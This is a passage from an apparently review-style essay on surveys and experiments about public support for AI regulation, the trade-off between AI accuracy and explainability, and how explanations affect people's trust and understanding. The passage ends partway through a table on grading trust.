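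Chung and colleagues measured people's perceived and actual knowledge of ChatGPT. Only perceived knowledge was related to how far people placed themselves above others. Together, the results suggest that people who feel knowledgeable think they can handle ChatGPT better than most, and then see less need for regulation. That would fit the prediction that false confidence lowers demand for oversight.

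The argument has two gaps. First, people who feel more capable than others may be right. Many people do use ChatGPT better than average, and the survey did not test how well anyone used it. Actual knowledge was unrelated to the feeling, which suggests that many people had poor grounds for it, but knowing facts about ChatGPT and using it well are different skills. Second, the survey question was about using the product, not understanding how it produces its answers, and a person can be an excellent and justifiably confident user of something completely opaque to them.

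Causation may also run the other way. People who dislike government regulation in general may prefer to believe that sensible people like themselves can manage without it.

On balance, the evidence suggests that knowledge and claimed knowledge relate differently to support for regulation. In two surveys, people who did well on a test supported regulation more than people who did badly, though only slightly more in one of them. In the two American surveys, people who were more confident in their own knowledge or ability supported regulation less or were more tolerant of unrestricted development. None of the researchers tested for false confidence by comparing people with the same test score who differ in how much they think they know. If confident low scorers want less oversight than less confident low scorers, false confidence probably matters. If confidence has the same effect among high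 scorers, it matters whether or not it is false.

### Politics, trust and fear of losing control

In *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli analysed telephone interviews with 1,506 people in Germany, conducted in June 2023, when the EU's AI Act was still a proposal. About 90% thought there should be legal requirements for AI. To calculate how one answer changes the likelihood of another, the researchers used a Bayesian network, a statistical model that links each answer to the few others it most directly depends on.

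Fear that AI would become uncontrollable made almost no difference to whether people wanted legal requirements, accounting for 0.4% of the variation in the model. People's opinion of the planned EU rules accounted for 32.9%, and their voting intention accounted for 13.4%. About 94% of left-wing voters wanted legal requirements, compared with 88% of right-wing voters and 84% of people who supported neither side or did not plan to vote.

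The same fear was strongly related to a different question, whether the EU's plans were strict enough. Among those who strongly agreed that they feared uncontrollable AI, 48% thought the plans were not strict enough, compared with 17% of those who strongly disagreed. Fear probably seemed irrelevant at first because nine in ten people want legal requirements, including majorities of both groups, so the groups differ only when asked how strict the rules should be.

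Cremaschi and colleagues report that fear accounted for 87.7% of the variation in opinions about how strict the rules are. This figure seems to describe variation in their statistical model's predictions. It would be implausibly high for individual opinions, because more than half of the most fearful people did not think the rules were too lax. Judging by the published probabilities, fear accounted for only about 9% of the variation in whether individuals thought the rules were too lax. That is still a meaningful relationship, but most of the disagreement had other causes.

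Opinions about the EU's plans were also based on little knowledge. About 77% of respondents had not heard of the plans before the interview, yet only 8% declined to give an opinion on their strictness. Most people must have been reacting to what the interviewer told them and to their general feelings about AI or the EU. If so, fear and a demand for stricter rules may both come from the same unease, without either causing the other.

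Whether political views predict support for regulation depends on how researchers measure politics. Lundgren and Tallberg found no difference between left and right in whether people thought AI requires regulation, but they defined left and right by views on income equality, public ownership and the welfare state. American polls ask about parties and find clear gaps. In the Annenberg survey, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little. Republicans may have been reluctant to say this because it partly meant criticising a government with a Republican president. When Navigator Research instead asked whether people wanted more regulation, the gap was smaller, with 74% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans in favour, and independents were the least supportive at 56%.

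Findings about trust are also inconsistent. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* used the 2023 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. Americans who trusted the government more, or saw more risk in AI, were more supportive of slowing AI development and banning some advanced systems, while those who trusted AI companies were less supportive. In the seven-country survey, neither kind of trust was clearly related to the view that AI requires regulation. The results probably differ, again, because the surveys asked different questions. Someone can think that AI requires regulation without trusting the present government to write it, but a ban means giving that government real power. When Lundgren and Tallberg's participants had to choose between governments and technology firms as regulators, trust in each did affect their choices.

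### Opacity or risk?

Among the beliefs in these surveys, perceived risk has the most consistent link with support for regulation. It predicts general support modestly and support for safety or stricter rules better. The evidence that beliefs about opacity predict support is much weaker, mainly because none of the surveys asked whether people thought anyone could follow an AI system's reasons for an output. The closest substitutes, unpredictable effects on society and fear of losing control, are both about what AI might do.

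Adding a question about opacity to the next survey would not be enough to show whether believing that AI is opaque leads people to support regulation. Patients might hear that nobody knows why a diagnostic system makes its mistakes, conclude that it is dangerous and therefore want strict rules. A standard analysis that controls for perceived risk would then show no effect of opacity, even though the belief about opacity led patients to want the rules. The order could also be reversed, with people first reading about harm from AI and then deciding that nobody can understand it.

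The same doubt about cause and effect applies to knowledge of AI. Learning about AI may make people more cautious, but cautious people may also read more about it. Following the same people over several years would show which came first.

Other technologies suggest that risk can create demand for regulation even when a technology is well understood. Engineers understand car brakes very well, and governments regulate them strictly because people die when brakes fail. Opacity without danger seems to create much less demand. Some weather forecasts now come from neural networks as opaque as any other, and there is no popular movement to regulate them.

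Opacity could still make people want more protection from a danger they already see. Experts who understand a hazard can say which precautions will work, but if a system is opaque, keeping it out of important decisions altogether may seem safer. A survey could test this by comparing people who see the same amount of risk in a particular use of AI but disagree about whether experts understand it. The two groups should want the same things if opacity matters only because it makes AI seem dangerous. If it also has a separate effect, people who think nobody understands the system should be more likely to ask for explanations, or to want a ban because they don't expect to get any.

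## Choosing between explanation and accuracy

People can ask for an explanation in a survey without giving anything up, but in practice, requiring one can make a system less accurate. Almost anyone can follow a formula that estimates a patient's risk from age, weight and sex, but an opaque neural network that combines hundreds of measurements may predict better. Simple models sometimes do as well as complicated ones. When they don't, someone has to choose between explanation and accuracy, and researchers have tried to find out which the public would choose.

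### Ratings at no cost

*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people, 246 from Britain and the rest from the United States. In the first study, 170 people each read about twenty uses of AI, from diagnosing patients to sorting photographs. They rated from 1 to 5 how important it was that the AI be explainable "even if it performs accurately", without having to choose between explainability and accuracy. The researchers called an AI explainable if its decision could be explained in non-technical terms.

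The median rating was 4 overall, 5 for parole reviews, 3 for political news reporting and 2 for organising pictures. Half of the participants read that the AI made the decision and half read that it only advised a human, but ratings did not differ significantly between the two groups.

Two further studies used samples that matched the American and British populations on age, sex and ethnicity. The researchers replaced "explainable" with "understandable" and got almost the same average in both countries, 3.70 and 3.68. High-stakes uses scored about 1.5 points higher than low-stakes ones. Uses that shared out something scarce, such as jobs or medical care, scored almost 0.6 points higher than the rest. But nearly every use that involved scarcity also involved high stakes, so these studies could not separate their effects.

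An experiment with 84 people varied stakes and scarcity separately. Participants considered five decisions about who gets a vaccine, whom rescuers reach first after a hurricane, which insurance claims to pay, whom to hire, and which standby passengers to let on a flight. Each decision came in four versions. In the vaccine case, for example, the flu was either mild or deadly, and the vaccine was either plentiful or very limited. High stakes raised the importance people gave to an explanation by 0.85 points, and scarcity raised it by 0.49. Another 36 people, out of 120 in total, failed the questions that checked whether they understood the task, which suggests that explainable AI is not easy to grasp from a few lines of instructions.

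Nussberger and colleagues tested whether people want explanations only from AI systems that are often wrong. They had 261 people rate the importance of an explanation for four AI models that were right 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. The average rating fell slightly as accuracy rose but was never below 3.72. Even the most accurate model was wrong one time in ten, though, so people may still have wanted an explanation to help them catch its errors.

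### The slider

In the last two studies, participants had to trade accuracy against explainability. For each of the five decisions, they chose their preferred mix on a slider that ran from an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" to one that was "completely explainable" but "not at all accurate".

On average, participants leaned towards accuracy, scoring −0.36 among the first 112 people and −0.32 in a larger study of 1,344. This reading assumes that zero is the midpoint and negative numbers favour accuracy. The published test results imply a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 1.4 in both studies, so opinions varied widely and many answers must have favoured explanation.

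More surprisingly, high stakes and scarcity pushed the slider further towards accuracy, even though the same conditions had made people rate explanation as more important.

These two results are compatible. If the flu is deadly, a wrong decision about who gets the vaccine could kill somebody, so people have more reason to want both correct decisions and an explanation of why someone was turned away. A rating of explanation measures only the desire for an explanation. The slider measures the difference between the two desires, so it moves towards accuracy whenever the desire for correct decisions grows faster. Nussberger and colleagues call the public's attitudes "capricious", which seems unfair, since someone with stable preferences could give both answers. Different people also took part in the rating and slider studies, so the results don't show anyone changing their mind.

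The researchers' better argument for worrying about the result draws on "intellectual debt", the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain's term for answers that people gain without understanding why they are right. A drug that works for unknown reasons may be dangerous in combination with another drug, and an opaque diagnostic system may similarly fail when a hospital connects it to a second system that allocates treatment. Participants were most willing to accept such answers where a failure would do the most damage. However, the instructions did not describe this danger, so it is hard to say that participants knowingly accepted it.

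The reversal is also slight. In the smaller study, everyone saw all four versions of each decision, and comparing a mild flu with a deadly one may have prompted them to give different answers. High stakes moved the average answer 0.42 points towards accuracy, and scarcity moved it 0.30. In the larger study, each person saw only one combination of stakes and scarcity, and the shifts were smaller, at 0.28 and 0.15.

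Nussberger and colleagues report these last two effects as d = 0.06 and d = 0.03. Here d expresses a difference in standard deviations, and researchers conventionally call 0.2 small. The reported values may be too low, because dividing the shifts by the spread of the answers gives roughly 0.2 and 0.1. On either calculation, knowing that the stakes are high does little to predict where a particular person will put the slider. In a further version that did not mention that stakes and scarcity could vary, scarcity had no significant effect.

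The slider itself may have favoured accuracy. One end was an AI that was "not at all accurate", which hardly anyone would want however well it explained itself. Nussberger and colleagues had excluded models that do little better than chance from their earlier study because such models are undesirable in themselves, but the slider's range included them. The other end was a perfectly accurate AI that explained nothing, which plenty of people would be happy with. Participants also could not tell how many more errors the AI would make for a given amount of explanation.

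The definitions were also unbalanced. Participants read that a more accurate AI makes fewer "mistakes", while a more explainable one lets people understand more about how it makes decisions. They were not told that an explanation can help people find a mistake or appeal against it. The researchers acknowledge that the word "mistakes" may have inflated how much people valued accuracy.

The public may also understand accuracy more broadly than statisticians do. In *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026) asked 777 American adults to weigh accuracy, fairness, privacy and resistance to tampering in decisions about insurance, hiring, prison sentences and mortgages. The study did not include explanation, but participants saw unfair or manipulated outcomes as failures of accuracy. If Nussberger's participants thought the same way, some who moved the slider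 towards accuracy may have believed they were also choosing fairness.

### Two juries and four decisions

In February 2019, two citizens' juries in Manchester and Coventry spent five days considering whether AI systems should explain themselves even if that makes them less accurate. Each jury had 18 members, who were chosen to resemble the population of England and paid £500. Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021) analysed the jurors' votes and reasons in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*.

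For each of four decisions, the jurors chose between three systems. System A followed explicit rules and could be fully explained, but was less accurate than a human expert. System B was as accurate as the expert and came with a partial explanation, which listed the factors that mattered but not how they affected the decision. System C used deep learning and was more accurate than the expert, but came with no explanation. The table shows how many of the 36 jurors voted for each system. The last column shows how many said it was very or fairly important for a person to receive an explanation.

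| Decision | System A | System B | System C | Explanation important |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 | 10 |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 | 13 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 | 24 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 | 26 |

In the two health decisions, the jurors overwhelmingly chose the system that explained nothing. One juror compared receiving a kidney to winning the lottery, where "you just need to know that you won". Others said that stroke patients don't usually ask how the doctor made the diagnosis. Jurors also linked accuracy to fewer rejected kidneys and less wasted time for specialists.

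Most jurors saw the other two decisions differently. They doubted that there was always one best person for a job, so they cared less about ranking applicants more accurately. They also thought rejected applicants and offenders could use an explanation to improve their prospects. They worried more about bias here than in the stroke scenario, because they expected data about people's careers and crimes to reflect past prejudice. Some, however, thought an AI might be less biased than a recruiter or police officer.

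What a person can do with an explanation seems to explain the jurors' votes better than the stakes do. High stakes cannot account for the pattern, because the jurors wanted more explanation in criminal justice, where a decision can take away someone's liberty. A patient who has had a stroke needs treatment right away and cannot argue with a scan, whereas an offender can dispute the facts or try to change. Nussberger's five decisions varied in their stakes, but participants were not told what anyone might do with an explanation, so the slider ratings could easily have failed to reflect this.

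The comparison between health and other uses has a flaw that van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge. In the health scenarios, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from the Stroke Association. In the others, they heard from recruitment agency staff and criminal justice experts, who would use the systems. Nobody who had lost a job or been locked up on a computer's advice gave evidence. Such a witness might have made the jurors even keener on explanation outside health care, so it isn't obvious that the choice of witnesses created the difference, though it could have affected its size.

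The results for recruitment were also unstable. The Manchester jurors split evenly between the three systems, while 14 of the 18 in Coventry chose System B. With groups this small, a few persuasive people can change the outcome.

McGrath (2021), in *Accuracy and Explainability in Artificial Intelligence*, reinterprets the juries' findings as evidence of ambivalence and argues that other measures and forms of explanation might have produced different results. The kidney votes support this reading. Thirteen jurors considered an explanation at least fairly important and 33 voted for System C, so at least ten did both. These jurors still wanted an explanation, but not enough to give up accuracy for it.

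### Six features of a medical AI

Ploug, Sundby and colleagues' *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, a Danish survey, seems to contradict the juries. In its conjoint experiment, 1,027 people each made 12 choices, picking one of three hospital AI systems or rejecting all three. The systems varied in six features, which the researchers drew from two focus groups and earlier research. The table shows how much weight each feature had in people's choices.

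| Feature | Weight | Least popular version | Most popular version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility for the decision | 46.8% | The system | A physician |
| Explanation | 27.3% | None | As explainable as a physician's decision |
| Discrimination | 14.8% | Not tested for biased decisions | Tested for biased decisions |
| Performance | 6.6% | As good as a physician | Significantly better than a physician |
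| Type of task | 3.0% | Planning treatment | Diagnosis |
| Severity of disease | 1.5% | Less severe and very severe diseases | Only less severe diseases |

Explanation had about four times the weight of performance in the Danish study, but 64 of the 72 votes on health decisions in the British juries went to the system that gave no explanation. The results probably differ more because the two studies offered people different choices than because Danes and Britons have different views.

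A weight in a conjoint experiment measures how much people care about the gap between the best and worst versions of a feature they saw, not how much they care about the feature in general. Ploug and colleagues assumed that no hospital would introduce an AI that performed worse than a physician, so even the least accurate system in their survey was as good as a doctor. Explanations, by contrast, ranged from as much as a doctor could give to none at all. Performance would surely have carried more weight if some systems had missed twice as many cancers as a doctor.

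Ploug and colleagues also published a score for every version of each feature, which shows how much it added to a system's appeal or took away from it. Adding up the scores for explanation and performance allows a rough comparison with the juries:

- **As good as a physician and just as explainable:** +0.79
- **As good as a physician but less explainable:** −0.59
- **Significantly better than a physician, with no explanation:** −0.57

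The last two resemble the juries' Systems B and C, and they are practically tied. The Danes clearly preferred a system that fully explained itself and performed at least as well as a doctor. The jurors could not choose such a system, because the only one that fully explained itself to them performed worse than a human expert.

Some disagreement remains, since the jurors preferred System C to System B by 64 votes to 7. They had five days of evidence, with specific illnesses and a patient to consider. The Danes had a short introduction, which said that AI was quite good at diagnosis but sometimes made errors, could treat patients unjustly and was hard to explain. They were also asked about an AI that would diagnose or treat them personally.

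*Determinants of Citizen Acceptability of Predictive Tools in Children's Social Care* (Bogiatzis-Gibbons, 2025) also suggests that vague accuracy labels such as "significantly better" might have reduced the apparent importance of accuracy. An earlier conjoint experiment by Horvath and colleagues on visas and parking permits found that accuracy had the largest effect on people's choices and transparency only a modest one.

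Bogiatzis-Gibbons planned a British experiment that replaces the labels with numbers. In its scenarios, social workers alone would wrongly close the cases of 10 at-risk children in every 100 referred, and a computer tool would reduce that number by between 0 and 10. A similar scale would show how many safe families avoid a needless investigation. Researchers could then estimate how many missed children people would accept in return for an explanation they can understand. That estimate would be more useful to a council than knowing that explanation has a weight of 27.3%.

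"As explainable as a physician's decision" is also an odd standard, because people tend to overestimate how well they understand doctors' decisions, as Cadario and colleagues found. Respondents may have thought they were asking for a detailed explanation when they were asking for the brief one a busy doctor gives. They also did not have to rely on the explanation alone. They cared most about having a physician take responsibility, and a doctor who answers for the decision may reassure people more than any account of how the system reached it.

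Transparency does even better when accuracy isn't one of the options. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (Carroll, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports a choice experiment with 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia. The experiment covered 11 ethical principles, from privacy to sustainability, but not accuracy. Transparency came near the top, along with privacy and fairness. The average ranking can hide indifference, though, because the largest group, 47% of participants, showed no particular preference for any principle except responsibility.

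### Errors or successes

In *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*, Hunsicker, König and Langer asked 468 participants, mostly British, to imagine choosing an AI system for an organisation to use. One system was 75% accurate and fully transparent, another was 85% accurate and partly transparent, and the third was 95% accurate and not transparent at all. The researchers told participants that all three were already in use elsewhere, so that none would seem useless.

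With these numbers, the overall preference for accuracy disappeared. The published average and spread imply that each system got about a third of the choices, so roughly one person in three accepted 20 more wrong decisions in every 100 for full transparency. This result makes it more likely that the "not at all accurate" end of Nussberger's slider pushed people towards accuracy. However, Hunsicker's participants were choosing for an organisation, and a manager who has to run a system may value transparency more than somebody who only receives its decisions.

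As in the juries, people leaned more towards accuracy in medicine. Participants choosing a system to diagnose an eye disease had about 1.9 times the odds of preferring a more accurate one compared with those choosing a system for hiring or credit scoring, and about 1.7 times the odds compared with those choosing one for criminal justice. These participants heard no witnesses, so differences between the juries' witnesses can't fully explain the gap between health and other uses. The difference is still modest, because the type of decision and the other experimental conditions together explained only about 4% of the variation in choices.

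Hunsicker and colleagues also tested whether wording matters. Half of the participants read about accuracy rates and the other half about error rates, so the same system was described as either right 95% of the time or wrong 5% of the time. The researchers expected participants who read about error rates to choose more accurate systems. The wording had no significant effect on their choices, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect.

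The wording did change what people thought of the system they had chosen. Those who had read about accuracy rates considered it more competent and trusted it more, both by just under 0.2 points on a five-point scale. A company could therefore make its product look slightly better by reporting successes, even if this wins it no extra customers.

This result partly addresses the worry about the word "mistakes" in Nussberger's instructions, since a similar change of wording had little effect here. But Hunsicker and colleagues changed only how they described performance, so they did not test the other imbalance in Nussberger's definitions, which included the harm that inaccuracy does but not the harm that opacity can do.

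People who were generally inclined to trust automated systems tended to choose accuracy, while those who enjoy exploring how technical systems work tended to choose transparency. Hunsicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that both groups may want control, which the first gets by picking a system that rarely fails and the second by being able to check it. A simpler possibility is that the second group just likes explanations.

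### Explanations that nobody opens

All of these choices were hypothetical. *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), used real money. Participants acted as loan officers and decided how a private American lender would allocate $10,000 loans between two unemployed borrowers. An AI had classed one borrower as low risk and the other as high risk. Participants could see these predictions, and many could also choose whether to see how the AI had made them.

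*Explanations on Mute*, a Harvard Business School AI Institute article about the research, reports that about 80% of participants chose to see the AI's predictions, but only about 45% chose to see the explanations. Seeing the explanation didn't make the AI less accurate, so based on the rating studies, nearly everyone should have wanted it.

A financial stake widened the gap between demand for predictions and demand for explanations. Some participants received a fixed bonus of $0.50, while others earned $1.00 only if the loan was repaid. Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, an online summary of the paper, reports that those with a stake in repayment were more eager to see the predictions but 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanations. They were especially likely to avoid explanations when they knew that race and gender might be mentioned.

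Wanting to avoid extra reading does not fully explain their choices. *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (Chan, 2025), a plan published in advance, included a version in which the borrowers differed by an irrelevant detail, whether their phone number was odd or even, instead of by race and gender. In that version, the difference between the two pay groups almost vanished. It also shrank when participants expected a purely financial explanation. Chan concludes that people with money at stake preferred not to find out whether the AI was discriminating, because they could then follow its advice with a clear conscience.

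Participants had reason to expect that an explanation would make it harder to treat the borrowers unequally. When explanations revealed that the AI had marked borrowers down for being female or non-white, participants were 7.4 percentage points more likely to treat the two borrowers equally. Altiorem describes this as a 40.6% increase, which implies a rise from about 18% to about 26%. Most people who learned of the discrimination therefore still did not treat the borrowers equally, so avoiding the explanation probably changed fewer loans than the headline finding suggests.

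Chan's participants also disapproved of this sort of ignorance in others. When they could cut the earnings of people who had followed the biased advice, they imposed penalties that were 51% higher on people who had chosen not to learn whether race and gender had played a part.

Participants who read an explanation in this experiment risked a guilty conscience or a smaller bonus, not lower accuracy. The experiment shows that people who use an AI system can have an interest in leaving its explanations unread, and the people it affects may never find out. Because participants were deciding about other people, it doesn't show that the public's stated wish for explanations is insincere. A borrower would presumably have been much keener to know whether the AI had marked her down for being a woman. The bonuses were tiny, so a bank employee whose career depends on profitable loans might be more tempted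 to avoid explanations, although a bank also has to worry about being sued.

In a second experiment, which removed the moral conflict, people still undervalued explanations. Participants considered a loan that the AI had labelled high risk, possibly because the borrower had been out of work for two years. They said how much they would pay to learn whether this gap was the reason. Then they learned, for free, that the borrower had spent those two years studying full-time for a professional certificate. This made the explanation more valuable, because if the gap was the reason for the label, they would know that the AI had misjudged the borrower. But the amount they were willing to pay fell by 25.6%, and it rose, by 23.7%, only when the researchers walked them through this reasoning.

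In any study that asks people to put a value on explanations, participants may give them up readily because they haven't thought of what they could do with them. Nussberger's participants were given only a definition, while the jurors had several days to think of uses and came up with quite a few in recruitment and criminal justice.

### What participants believed about opacity

None of these studies shows whether people accept opaque systems because they believe that nobody can explain AI. Most of the researchers told participants how explainable each system was and recorded what they chose, without asking about this belief.

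Nussberger and colleagues came closest to measuring the belief, which the surveys on regulation did not ask about. At the start of their first study, they asked participants how well people with and without training in computer science can explain how an AI reaches its decisions. But the paper's main text does not report whether the answers were related to how important participants considered explanations. Their data are public, so others could check.

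Van der Veer and colleagues had juries vote on how important explanations were, but did not measure what jurors thought anyone could know about AI. Ploug and colleagues measured trust in health care and technology, and fears and hopes about AI, none of which had much effect on people's choices. Carroll and colleagues looked at general attitudes to AI and knowledge of it. Hunsicker and colleagues asked participants to rate how understandable their chosen system was, but only after describing it as fully, partly or not at all transparent, so the ratings largely reflect that description. Chan's participants estimated how well the AI would perform, which is a belief about accuracy.

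The omission matters because people can choose an opaque system for different reasons. One juror might think that saving a stroke patient is more important than any explanation. Another might assume that an explanation of something so complicated would be incomprehensible or made up, and that nothing would be lost without it. Both would vote for System C, but only the second might change their vote on learning that specialists can now read some of what goes on inside a large model, or that a simpler system would work just as well.

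The researchers also told participants that accuracy and explanation conflict, and participants had little choice but to believe them. Outside an experiment, such a claim may be false. When a scheme for distributing Covid-19 vaccines put administrators ahead of frontline health workers, the officials responsible blamed a "very complex algorithm". Nussberger and colleagues note that it was a fairly simple formula that somebody had written by hand. People who accepted the officials' excuse therefore went without an explanation for no gain in accuracy.

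## What explanations do to trust and understanding

Explaining an AI system to people may improve their understanding of it, raise their trust in it, or both. In practice, their trust is warranted if they rely on the system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong.

Many experiments measure only whether explanations increase people's trust in an AI, not whether that trust is better founded. Suppose a loan officer uses an AI that misjudges one applicant in ten. An explanation could raise her trust by persuading her to accept all ten judgments, including the wrong one. If it instead helped her spot the mistake, her trust would be better founded, even if she ended up trusting the system less.

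### Feeling that one understands

*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people who feel they understand a model can predict what it will do. Participants played private lenders on a fictional website. They saw 16 loan requests at a time, each with an AI's estimate of the risk that the borrower would miss a payment. The model combined 100 decision trees, too many for anyone to follow. Coloured shading showed how much each fact about a borrower had raised or lowered the estimate. For example, having three or more dependants lowered one borrower's estimated risk by seven percentage points.

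A moderator guided 40 people from a university mailing list through the study by video call. Another 107 people, all online workers with degrees, took part alone and first studied the estimates without any explanations. The table shows participants' average rating of their own understanding, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| After this stage | With a moderator | Alone |
|---|---|---|
| Studying the estimates without explanations | not included | 4.33 |
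| Exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Predicting the model's estimates | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing their own test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The explanations made the online workers feel they understood more, but by the end they rated their understanding lower than before they had seen any. The test had eight questions, most of which asked what risk the model would give a new borrower. Someone who guessed would get 1.86 right on average. The moderated group averaged 2.85 and the online workers 2.66, so people had learned a little about the model.

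This is another example of the illusion of explanatory depth, but writing out an explanation reduced it only in the moderated group. The online workers stayed confident until they saw their results. They spent an average of 3.8 minutes exploring the explanations, compared with 9.8 minutes in the moderated group, so they may not have thought hard enough to notice the gaps in their understanding.

Everyone who took the test had already seen the explanations, so the study cannot show how much, if any, of what participants knew came from them. Part of the final drop must also come from doing badly on a hard test, which would make most people feel less expert. But the results still cast doubt on studies that rely on people's own ratings, because most participants did not realise how little they could predict. The feeling of understanding that Cadario and colleagues' brief explanations produced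 could be just as fragile.

### Three bathrooms in a small apartment

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people make better decisions when they can see how a model works. In four experiments, 3,800 people in total estimated the selling prices of New York apartments with help from a model, a simple formula that added or subtracted money for features such as floor area. Some participants saw the formula, including the $350,000 it added for each bathroom, while others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two features or eight, but the researchers chose apartments for which both versions nearly always gave the same price, so that only the presentation differed.

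In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature formula were much better at guessing what the model would predict. But they did not follow its predictions more closely on ordinary apartments, where doing so would have made their own estimates more accurate.

The researchers also invented a 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it at $1.5 million, which was clearly too high. People who could see the formula gave estimates closer to this price than people who could not, and those who saw the two-feature formula estimated $1.48 million on average. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the American median, produced the same pattern.

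This is surprising because the formula showed that each bathroom adds $350,000, which should make people doubt the value it gives a third bathroom. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the formula gave people too much to look at, so they overlooked the odd apartment. The fourth experiment supports this idea, since a message pointing out unusual apartments removed the difference. But if too much information were the cause, people with the eight-feature formula should have stayed closest to the mistaken price, and instead people with the two-feature formula did.

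Another possible explanation is that people who can work out the model's price become attached to it. That cannot be the whole explanation either, because the effect also appeared in the fourth experiment, in which participants did not guess the model's price. The effect did not appear in the third experiment, in which participants estimated every price themselves before seeing the model.

The evidence about mistakes comes from only two unusual apartments, and the results for the less extreme one were weaker. The harm also seems easy to prevent with a warning or by having people make their own estimate first. In a different setting, Janssen, Hartog and colleagues (2022) found that explainable AI combined with experience helped decision-makers detect incorrect suggestions, although even experienced people missed some.

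### Chatbots that explain their own answers

The lending and apartment experiments predate ChatGPT and used numbers and colours as explanations. A chatbot can instead give reasons for its answer in fluent sentences. After their interviews with ChatGPT users, Kim and colleagues ran an experiment with 308 people on how such explanations affect reliance. People relied more on answers that came with supporting details, whether or not the answers were correct.

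As with the apartments, information that might have exposed a mistake made people more likely to accept it. How much this matters depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. If it is right 95 times in 100, relying on it more will usually help, but the five errors become harder to catch. Better models should therefore reduce the total harm but not eliminate it.

People relied less on incorrect answers when the answers came with sources or when the explanations contradicted themselves. The finding about sources is encouraging, but it fits poorly with the behaviour of the students who trusted Copilot's citations without opening them. Sources may help mainly when people have a reason to check them. Contradictions may become rarer as models improve, and an answer can be wrong even when its explanation is consistent.

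The explanations in this experiment supported the answer but did not describe how the model had produced it. This hardly matters for a maths problem, where people can check the steps themselves, but it matters much more if a chatbot tells someone why it rejected their job application, because the applicant cannot tell whether the stated reason affected the decision.

### Explanations with nothing in them

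People who trust a system more after receiving an explanation may be responding to the explanation's content or just to being given one. Researchers separate these two effects with "placebic" explanations, which sound like explanations but contain no useful information.

The idea comes from an experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, in which a researcher asked 120 people at a library copier to let them go first. When the researcher had only a few pages to copy, 60% agreed without being given a reason, 94% agreed when the researcher claimed to be in a rush, and 93% agreed when given the empty reason "because I have to make copies". People were less willing to accept the empty reason when the researcher had more pages to copy.

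Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested explanations in a mock-up of a diet app. Thirty people used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight but disliked salad. The app recommended a salad for lunch. One group got no explanations. Another got real ones, for example that the app used age, weight and height to calculate a minimum calorie intake. A third got empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm."

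| Out of 10 people in each group | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Agreed that they felt they had understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The empty explanations worked about as well as the real ones, although six people strongly agreed that they trusted the algorithm after a real explanation, compared with three after an empty one. Each group had only ten people, all with a background in IT, so small differences mean little. The "empty" explanations also had some content. One included a promise that the recommended meal would give the best result because the algorithm had calculated it. All four people in that group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother, so they may have been responding to the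 promise.

Two larger tests from 2025 also measured what people learned. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) had online workers practise chess puzzles with an AI assistant. The assistant gave either useful explanations, such as that a pawn move attacks the king and a rook at once, or empty ones, such as just that the move was the most advantageous. Participants found the two kinds equally satisfying, but only the useful ones improved their scores in a later test.

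In *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), the same researchers asked 189 Americans at what age imaginary people should start claiming Social Security, the US state pension, to receive the most money. Participants practised on ten cases with useful explanations, empty ones or none, then did ten more without help. Those given useful explanations made significantly smaller errors than those given empty ones, and earned higher bonuses than both other groups. Those given empty explanations did no better than those given none. Again, participants rated both kinds of explanation equally satisfying.

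These studies offer the best evidence here that explanations can improve understanding, but researchers wrote the explanations, and the topics were chess and pensions. People can apply a rule about pensions to the next case, but a short rule for predicting what a large neural network will do next is much harder to find.

Empty explanations raise trust only some of the time. In one of the earlier experiments that Shymanski and colleagues review, they increased trust when people thought a human had given them, but not when they seemed to come from a machine. In another, they made human content moderators seem less biased but had no such effect for AI moderators. In a third, however, they made people agree with an AI classifier much more often. People may examine a machine's reasons more critically than a human's in some settings, which would fit Bonezzi and colleagues' finding that people demand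 more explanation from algorithms, but these results are too mixed to show that they do.

### How much to tell a disappointed student

More information does not necessarily produce more trust either. *How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016) begins with a university class in which some teaching assistants had marked more harshly than others. The students calmed down when the instructor promised to correct for this, but became upset again when they saw their original and adjusted grades.

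Kizilcec ran an experiment with 103 learners in an online course who had submitted essays for other learners to grade. An algorithm adjusted the grades for each grader's bias and accuracy. Some learners saw only their final grade, some also read how the algorithm adjusted grades, and others saw the individual grades and adjustments as well. Their trust, rated from 0 to 6, depended on whether they had received a lower grade than they had given themselves.

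| What learners saw | Grade lower than expected | Grade about as expected |
|---|---|---|
| Final grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Grade and description of the procedure | 3.72 | 3.70 |
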